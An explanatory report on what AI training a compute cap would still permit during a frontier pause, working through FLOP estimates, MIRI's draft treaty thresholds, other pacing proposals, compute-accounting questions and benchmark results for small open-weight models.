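# The Value of AI Training Below a Compute Cap During a Frontier Pause

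## What would a training compute cap forbid, and what would it leave open?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are large enough to be written as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP means a one followed by 24 zeros. Models have generally become more capable as developers used more compute to train them, so several proposals for pausing the most advanced AI work would set a compute cap, a legal limit on the FLOP that any one training run may use. Developers could keep training models below the cap, but no training run could exceed it until the pause ended.

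The value of the permitted training is a separate question from whether a pause is a good idea. The world would give up less in a pause that left room for better medical models and cheap assistants than in one that left room for nothing useful. The value of the permitted training depends on the details of the cap, and also on the powerful models built before the pause, which would still exist.

### Counting the operations

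A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output. Training adjusts the parameters. In pre-training, the developer starts with random parameters and runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, changing the parameters slightly after each batch to improve its predictions of the next token. The resulting model knows a lot about language, code and facts but is poor at following instructions. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, or uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do work. It also takes compute, but it doesn't change the parameters.

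A rule of thumb gives the compute for pre-training a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, pass the token through the model, and the other four work out how to change the parameters. Inference needs only the first two. Only active parameters count because many recent models use a small share of their parameters for each token. A model with 10 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 60% of a 10^24 FLOP cap. Doubling the active parameters would exceed the cap unless the developer trained on fewer tokens.

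An inspector can calculate the same total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is rated at 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A thousand H100s running at half that speed would perform 10^24 FLOP in a bit more than three weeks.

Both calculations can be done before the model exists, which is the main reason proposals limit FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers want to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that nobody can know what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Outsiders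 can also check compliance with a FLOP limit by monitoring chips, and developers are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

FLOP is only a loose measure of capability, though, as MIRI concedes. With better data and algorithms, a smaller training run can produce a more capable model than a larger one. Researchers understand the effect of pre-training compute reasonably well but are much less sure how compute affects capability in post-training or at inference. There are also disputes about how to count FLOP. People usually raise these problems as safety concerns, because a dangerous model might fall under the limit, but they matter just as much for usefulness, because models below a cap could become better than models trained with the same compute are now.

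### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the fullest design for a cap. It is a treaty drafted in November 2025 by MIRI's Technical Governance Team for a coalition led by the United States and China. No government has adopted it, and the drafters say the political will does not exist. But it has numbers, definitions and an inspection procedure, so one can work out what it would permit.

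| FLOP in the run | Training a new model | Further training of a model that predates the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the coalition grants a carve-out | Banned |

The right-hand column exists because the agreement counts any training of a model that predates it as post-training, whatever method the developer uses, and the limit on post-training is ten times lower. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them with parameters that anyone can download. They argue that people can't feasibly be stopped from using those, but can be stopped from making large modifications. The ban as worded would also cover post-training above 10^23 FLOP on a new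 model, although the commentary makes clear that it is aimed at older ones. Developers can't reduce the count by using a lower-precision 8-bit format, because each operation still counts as a full one.

Training runs in the middle band are allowed only under heavy restrictions. Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must give the coalition's technical body all the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the draft more broadly bans research into better training algorithms. The technical body can request copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. A hospital consortium or university laboratory could in principle meet these requirements, but we can't tell from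 the draft how many would choose to or how long approval would take.

A training run below 10^22 FLOP requires no paperwork, but any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full rated speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and 730 days to perform 10^24. A small group with its own unmonitored machines could therefore do modest training freely but could not realistically reach the cap. Larger users could still access their chips remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

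The exemptions could matter more for beneficial uses than the cap itself. The technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exemption can either permit a supervised run larger than 10^24 FLOP or create a presumption of approval for runs in the monitored band. Either the United States or China could veto it. In principle, a specialised medical model might face no fixed ceiling, while a general chatbot of the same size would be illegal. In practice, this would require two rival governments to agree, model by model or class by class, that a system is narrow enough.

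MIRI says the main goal of the cap is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and adds that a threshold set too low would leave a huge amount of value unused. On this account, useful training below the cap is part of the agreement's purpose. MIRI acknowledges that the number is a guess made under heavy uncertainty. Nobody knows how many FLOP would suffice for superintelligence, so the team chose a figure somewhat below the training compute of strong open models of 2025, partly to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms before any treaty took effect.

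MIRI recommends keeping new models less capable than the existing frontier as a precaution, because it cannot tell how far above that frontier the danger begins. It does not treat holding AI at its present level as a goal in itself. The technical body can propose changes to the thresholds, and its director-general can impose urgent changes for thirty days, after which keeping them requires the agreement of the United States and China. If models under the cap became much better than expected, their users would benefit, but the improvement would also be an obvious reason to lower the cap.

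### Other ways to draw the line

Before MIRI's design, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an international treaty in 2023 whose central provision was a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. MIRI's draft shares the general idea but is much more specific about how governments would find the chips and what they would allow below the cap.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI". The bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. This threshold is ten times MIRI's limit. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and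 Casar from earlier that month, gave no FLOP figure for the pause. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems.

Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Besides its compute test, the bill would ban systems with "precursor" traits such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, and a model trained with well under 10^25 FLOP might have some of these. It is also unclear how the pause would treat further training of large existing models, for which MIRI's draft has an explicit allowance. These questions may not need settling soon. The bill had no number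 when its sponsors unveiled it, no further action appears to have followed by early December, and it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The compute thresholds in existing law, and in one U.S. bill, place extra duties on developers but, unlike a cap, still let them train the model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53 requires disclosure and incident reporting at 10^26 FLOP. The same figure appears in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill for a federal evaluation programme.

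Much of the 2026 debate has settled on the word "pacing". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes it from a pause and defines it as choosing how fast AI development goes, with the option of speeding up again when security and institutions can cope. Leicht also complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and the proposals support this complaint, since they limit quite different things.

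AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, sets out four options, and none of them is a FLOP cap:

- a temporary pause, for instance by making frontier companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers;
- a minimum share of compute for outside customers (say 70%) and another for published safety research (say 25%);
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research;
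- a ceiling on the risk that each company creates, as judged by independent assessors.

Similarly, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress as AI takes over AI research.

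OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, together with other measurements. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but they warn that companies could game the measure and that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If the second concern is right, a limit on pre-training alone leaves the more important route open, and MIRI's separate limit on post-training seems less excessive than it might at first.

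These schemes differ a lot in how they treat smaller models. The strict version of the pause, which reserves all compute for customers, would stop a frontier company from training even a tiny model, while a start-up outside the rule could continue. The nine-month rule restricts research tools but does not limit the size of training runs. A simple perplexity limit would let a company train a model of any size, provided the model predicted text no better than existing ones. Only a FLOP cap would set the same fixed size limit for everyone and allow any training run below it.

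### What a new model has to beat

Under MIRI's agreement, people may keep using every model that existed before the pause, including those far above the cap. The most capable of these models make up the frozen frontier, which stays in use but has no larger successors. The value of training below the cap therefore has to be estimated relative to a world where people have the frozen frontier and nobody trains anything new.

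A small model released during the pause might translate documents very well, but it adds nothing if a frozen model already does so equally well at the same price. To add value, it has to be better at something, cheaper to run, more private, more specialised or more widely available. A clinic that cannot send patient records to an outside company, for example, needs a model on its own machines. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, already meet that need, and the old ones would remain legal. A new model therefore helps the clinic only to the extent that it beats the best open-weight model from before the pause. If some of the strongest frozen models are available only through one company, at that company's price, a decent open model could be worth a lot to people the company does not serve.

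AI would also become more useful in the comparison world. Businesses would keep learning how to use the models they had, and programmers would write better prompts and connect the models to better tools. MIRI's restrictions on training methods do not cover these techniques, because they leave the models' parameters unchanged. Such gains require no new training, so they do not count towards the value of training. Fine-tuning, a comparatively small amount of post-training that adapts an existing model to a subject or task, does count, even when it starts from one of the frozen models, because it is new training.

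The date of the pause also matters. MIRI chose its thresholds with the models and algorithms of mid-2025 in mind and imagined the agreement taking effect a year or two later. Each month of delay raises the level at which the frontier is frozen, and therefore the standard a new small model must meet. It also gives developers more time to learn to train small models well, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

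## Which models could still be trained at each cap level?

Because training compute is roughly six times a model's active parameters times its training tokens, a cap limits the product of those two numbers and leaves the developer to choose the balance. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

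6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's training run used more than three times MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. To train a model of the same size within the limit, DeepSeek would have had to stop at about 4.5 trillion tokens.

Other combinations of model size and training tokens also fit under a 10^24 FLOP cap. Training a model with 3 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 27 billion parameters reaches 10^24 after about 6 trillion tokens. Google trained a model of that size, Gemma 3 27B, on 14 trillion tokens, which took 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even a very small model can exceed a 10^23 cap if it is trained on enough tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

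A cap favours mixture-of-experts models because they use only a few of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count towards training compute. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese research project, describes two models trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens. The dense model has 8.6 billion parameters and took 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The mixture-of-experts model has 32 billion parameters but activates only 3.8 billion per token, so it took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half as much.

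The rule is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation needed for long texts. For tiny models, the result also depends on whether one counts the parameters that convert tokens to numbers and back. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) comes to 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP without them and 3.6 × 10^22 with them. When a developer doesn't give a token count, one can estimate compute from the chips and training time instead. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model developed under a South Korean government programme for national AI models, with pre-training planned around 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 is rated at about 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips averaged 40% of that, the budget was about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so even a mid-sized national project can go well over MIRI's limit.

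### Models just under each line

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes compute estimates for many models and labels its confidence in each. In the table below, "calculated" means the estimate is six times active parameters times pre-training tokens, which excludes post-training. Each cost is for a training run that uses all the compute the cap allows.

| Cap (FLOP) | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Cost of a run at the cap |
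|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 9.6 × 10^22 | Calculated | $0.1–0.5 million |
| 10^23 | K2-Horizon 0.9B (2026) | 3.0 × 10^22 | Calculated | $0.1–0.5 million |
| 10^24 | Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 8.6 × 10^23 | Calculated | $1–5 million |
| 10^24 | Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 6.5 × 10^23 | Calculated | $1–5 million |
| 10^24 | LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | 5.4 × 10^23 | Calculated | $1–5 million |
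| 10^25 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | Calculated; Epoch AI gives the same figure | $10–50 million |
| 10^25 | GLM-5 (2026) | 6.8 × 10^24 | Calculated | $10–50 million |
| 10^25 | Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | Estimated by Epoch AI | $10–50 million |
| 10^26 | GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | Estimated by Epoch AI, "speculative" | $100–500 million |
| 10^26 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 3.3 × 10^25 | Estimated by Epoch AI | $100–500 million |
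| 10^26 | Kimi K3 (2026) | About 1.9 × 10^25 | Calculated, assuming 30 trillion tokens | $100–500 million |

The figures for closed models are much less reliable than the others. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter or token counts, so Epoch AI inferred the training compute of some of their models from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one older DeepSeek model, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An error of that size could change whether a model falls under a given cap.

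The low end of each cost range assumes that the developer rents H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at half their rated 16-bit speed, so 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours. The high end is based on Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025). *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* puts the cost of a 3 × 10^24 FLOP run in Brazil and Mexico at $8–14 million on H100s. This estimate charges the full purchase price of the chips to a single run, although the owner could reuse them, and assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic. On older A100 chips, the cost rises to $19–32 million.

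Neither method includes the cost of staff or failed experiments. The rental method roughly agrees with the little that companies have disclosed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimated that the training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $40 million to rent.

A university consortium or a mid-sized company could pay for a project at the 10^24 cap, but only a few dozen organisations in the world could consider one at the 10^26 cap.

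The largest known training run is far above all four lines. Epoch AI lists it as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times MIRI's limit. Grok 4 was still the largest on Epoch AI's list in September 2026, probably because developers haven't disclosed the compute used in larger runs since then. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run by now would be around 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

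Companies have had enough chips to train a model at Grok 4's scale. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. At 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP each, those runs total over 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the site's owner could have matched Grok 4's training compute in five or six weeks. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, plots Epoch AI's cost estimates and finds that the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's.

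### Open-weight models above the caps

A model's training compute determines which side of a cap it falls on, whether or not people can download it. Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameters Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

The flagship open models of 2026 all exceed MIRI's compute limit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 3% below 10^25 FLOP. The smaller one, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, for a total of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

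Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in *Kimi K3* (2026). The model card lists 104 billion active parameters, so training on 16 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 FLOP, compared with 2.7 × 10^26 if all the parameters were active. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, on roughly 30 trillion tokens in total. A similar amount would put K3 near 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. K3 is therefore very probably above a 10^25 cap and below a 10^26 one.

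Some newer models are smaller by this measure. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a model that activates 8 or 16 billion parameters and whose base version performs about as well as V4-Pro's. If DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens again, pre-training took between 1.5 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a fraction of V4-Pro's total but over MIRI's limit.

If a pause began today with a 10^24 cap, nobody could train a replacement for any of these models from scratch at the same size. New open-weight models would look more like Gemma 3 12B or LLM-jp-4.

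### What counts towards the total

DeepSeek-V4-Pro would quite likely be illegal under a 10^25 cap if post-training counted, although its pre-training alone is below that level. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, using worked examples and reinforcement learning. It then combined their skills in a single model through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. The total would exceed the cap if post-training used just 3% as much compute as pre-training. For comparison, the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, an early reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, took about a fifth of V3's pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI.

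Epoch AI made that comparison in a joint essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. They argue that a single FLOP total is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. How the rest of the compute was counted hardly mattered when pre-training took 90–99% of it, but now it matters a lot, and existing rules differ. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, counted pre-training and post-training compute. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model.

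**Reinforcement learning** compute is hard to count because much of it goes into producing attempts rather than training on them. Suppose a developer has a model of DeepSeek-V3's size generate a trillion tokens of attempts, then trains it on the best tenth. Generating the attempts takes 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, at two operations per active parameter per token, and the training takes 2.2 × 10^22, at six. If both count, this nearly exhausts the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for modifying an existing model. If only the training counts, the developer could do all of this four times. Repeating R1-Zero's reinforcement learning on V3 would take about six times that allowance.

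Counting the compute used to generate **synthetic data** can also put a model over the cap. Microsoft trained phi-4, a dense model with 14 billion parameters, on about 10 trillion tokens, which took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI reports that generating its synthetic data, with help from OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o, took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a 10^24 cap, phi-4 would be legal if the rules followed Biden's order but illegal if they followed the AI Act.

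Including the teacher's training compute in a distilled model's total has a larger effect than any other accounting choice. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a very large one called Behemoth. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on 22 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth was 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Maverick is well below a 10^25 cap on its own, but about five times the cap if Behemoth is included. Current policies generally count only the student's own training.

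This would be a central question during a pause, because the existing frontier models would be excellent teachers and are already trained. Counting a teacher's training compute toward each student's total would ban distillation from every frontier model at any of the four caps, except perhaps the highest. Counting none of the teacher's compute would let developers below the cap benefit from training runs hundreds of times larger than any they could legally do. A compromise would be to count only the compute the teacher uses to generate the student's training data. If Kimi K3 wrote a trillion tokens for a student, that would add about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of MIRI's limit. Another question is how to count a group of teachers trained specifically for distillation. Moonshot trained nine such teachers for Kimi K3 and distilled them into one model, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical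 Report*.

Whether a model fits under a cap can depend on whether the cap counts successive training runs together. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. Epoch AI's figure of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for K2.5 is roughly the sum of both stages, while a rule that applied to each run separately would count about half as much.

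If a cap applies only to single runs, developers can get around it by splitting a long run into several short ones. Ten fine-tunes of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each starting from the result of the last, would each stay under a 10^23 limit but together use nine times that amount. A cumulative limit would prevent this, but someone would have to record which earlier models each model was built from. That seems manageable for a company's own models. It would be much harder for an open-weight model that several groups have modified in turn, some of them on machines too small to need monitoring.

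Even a complete and honest count of training compute would treat every operation as equal, but Epoch AI's essay argues that some improve a model more than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and its additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The same compute spent on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. However, Epoch AI is guessing that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also spends longer on each answer. Better tools and software around a model make it more capable without any more training compute.

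The essay nevertheless recommends keeping compute thresholds, for much the same practical reasons as MIRI, and suggests using them to identify models for closer review. This works well for a disclosure law, where miscounting compute leads to some unnecessary paperwork or a missed report. Under a cap, no further review would follow the count unless inspectors approved runs individually, as in MIRI's draft, so the counting rules would directly determine which models could be trained.

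### How many models each line would affect

The number of models falls steeply as training compute rises. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). At about the same time, MIRI counted 50 to 100 above 10^24. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, and Epoch AI could not confidently rule out another 22 models. Kumar and Manning counted two models above 10^26 in April 2025 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025).

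All of these numbers were growing fast. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one), and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Using a different method, Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Both projections count new base models and leave out the many variants people make from them.

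It is hard to tell whether the projections are on track. Epoch AI's table and its older list together give estimates above 10^26 for at least three models (Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4). That is far fewer than 10, but the table has no compute figure for most of the leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several of them may well be above 10^26. The latest published counts are in effect from mid-2025.

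Small runs are numerous but use very little of the world's training compute. Kumar and Manning found that in 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run used 90% of all training compute, and models more than a hundred times smaller than the largest used about 1%. In their data, the share used by runs below a given size is roughly proportional to that size. If this pattern still held when the largest run was Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, all runs below 10^24 FLOP together would have used between 0.1% and 0.4% of the total. A pause with MIRI's cap would therefore leave most kinds of small project legal while idling, or freeing for other work, nearly all the chips that companies now use for training, so developers would reach the cap long before they ran out of hardware.

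## How good are general models trained well below the frontier?

Companies already train many small open-weight models with a tiny fraction of frontier compute, so their test results give a fair idea of what people could still build during a pause. In 2025, the best of these models typically matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier on popular benchmarks. They are much further behind on obscure facts and long, complicated tasks.

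### Level with GPT-5 on a single chip

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines about ten benchmarks into a score called the Intelligence Index. In April 2026 it compared two new open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The table shows results from the company's *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Labels such as "medium" and "xhigh" show how much reasoning the user asks a model to do before it answers.

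| Model | Total parameters | Intelligence Index | Factual-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Undisclosed | 57 | Not given |
| GLM-5.1 (best open-weight model) | Much larger than 32 billion | 51 | Not given |
| Qwen3.5 397B A17B | 397 billion | 45 | −30 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 42 | −42 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | Undisclosed | 42 | −10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 39 | −45 |
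| GPT-5 (low) | Undisclosed | 39 | −10 |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 35 billion | 37 | Not given |

Calling this "GPT-5 level" is a little generous, because GPT-5 was not run at its highest setting and the best closed models were by then 15 points ahead of Qwen3.5 27B. The result is still striking for models this small. Both fit on one H100 at 16-bit precision, and compressed versions run on a MacBook.

The small models were better than GPT-5 at agentic work, which involves using software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on the company's Agentic Index, compared with 46 for GPT-5 (medium). Gemma 4 31B completed 36% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests work on a computer's command line, compared with 27% for GPT-5 (low). Small models had also improved quickly. Gemma 3, a March 2025 model that did not reason before answering, scored 10 on the index. Gemma 4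 31B scored 32 with its reasoning turned off.

Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B are probably too large to train under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3.5 35B A3B, with only 3 billion active parameters, is a better guide to what that cap allows. It scored 37, five points below Qwen3.5 27B and 20 below the frontier at the time.

### Why small models know fewer facts

The factual-knowledge scores come from AA-Omniscience, a test in which models answer specialised questions without looking anything up. A correct answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. A negative score means the model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

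A model has to store a minor official's date of birth in its parameters because it can't work the date out from other facts, and a model with fewer parameters has room for fewer such facts. Extra reasoning doesn't help much if the fact isn't there. GPT-5, for example, scored −10 at both low and medium effort. Agentic skill relies more on general procedures, such as reading an error message and trying a fix, which a model can reuse in many tasks. Tools also let the model check its work and look up what it doesn't know.

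The comparison within Alibaba's model family supports this explanation, because the 397-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher on facts than the 27-billion one but only three points higher on the whole index. Size probably isn't the only cause, though, because the facts score also depends on how readily a model declines to answer instead of guessing, and developers can train a model to do that without making it larger.

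Agentic skill also depends partly on model size. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released Inkling Small, which has less than a third of the parameters of its larger model, Inkling. The smaller model scored 40 on the index, against 41 for Inkling, and did slightly better on graduate-level science questions (89% against 87%). But it did worse on agentic tasks and factual knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size*.

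A developer could recover some of the missing knowledge without exceeding a compute cap. The number of facts a model can store depends more on its total parameters than on its active parameters, so a very large mixture-of-experts model could store more facts with about the same training compute, though it would no longer fit on a laptop. Connecting a small model to a search engine or a company's own documents is often easier.

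### A harder test in late 2026

Small models briefly appeared to have almost caught up. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, scored 52 on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index then in use. That was one point behind two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

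In October, Artificial Analysis replaced many of the tests in its index. On version 5, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 at its highest setting (Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*). The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 (Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59 (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Qwen3.8 27B is still strong for its size, since the median score of comparable models is 11.

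Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* explains that a change in score between versions can come from the new tests as well as from the models, so the drop from 52 to 20 doesn't mean that the model got worse. It is more useful to compare models on the same version. On version 5, the best small models score 45 points below the frontier.

Missing factual knowledge can explain less than half of the 45-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Qwen3.8 27B. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the total weight and HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, 10%. Half of the HLE-Diamond questions test knowledge, so even a perfect score for the first model and a zero for the second on all the factual material would account for only 20 points. At least 25 points must therefore come from reasoning, coding, scientific work and office work.

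Many of the new tests involve long jobs. AA-Briefcase uses tasks from business projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of files to search. In FrontierCode 2.0, the model has to change real software and is graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks. The April results suggested that a 27-billion-parameter model could perform competitively in agentic work, but that now seems true only of shorter or more familiar tasks.

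Another possible reason for the wider gap is that open-weight developers had tuned their models to the old tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) built 60% of version 5 from tests with private questions or hidden answers, which are harder to train for. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12 in that version. Tuning that inflated the old scores could explain this, but version 5 also introduced harder tasks, which would spread the scores out too.

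Small models have kept improving since August. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which puts models from different periods on one scale. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* listed Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini as the top models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, both scoring 300 on this index. Gemma 4 31B, one of the two best in April, now scores 253, slightly below the 256 of K2 Horizon 7B, which has less than a quarter as many parameters.

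Qwen4 35B A3B is particularly relevant to a 10^24 cap because it also has only 3 billion active parameters. It scores 40 points higher than its predecessor of the same size, Qwen3.6 35B A3B, which scores 260. That gain is about as large as the difference between Qwen3.8 27B with full reasoning (303) and with none (262) in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, from November. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 with full reasoning and 10 with none. The latest generation is therefore a real improvement at a fixed size, but the gain is small next to the 45 points separating these models from the frontier.

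### How many months behind?

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in index points, and it depends less on how hard the tests are. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The researchers first worked out how large a model would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a card that cost less than $2,500 and has about 29.8 GiB of usable memory. With parameters compressed to 4 bits, a model needs about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so 40 billion parameters take up about 20 GiB. The rest holds the text the model is working on and some supporting software. For the earlier RTX 4090, they set the limit at 28 billion parameters. They then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open models within these limits and another to the scores of the best models of any size, and measured the average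 distance between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions in many academic subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
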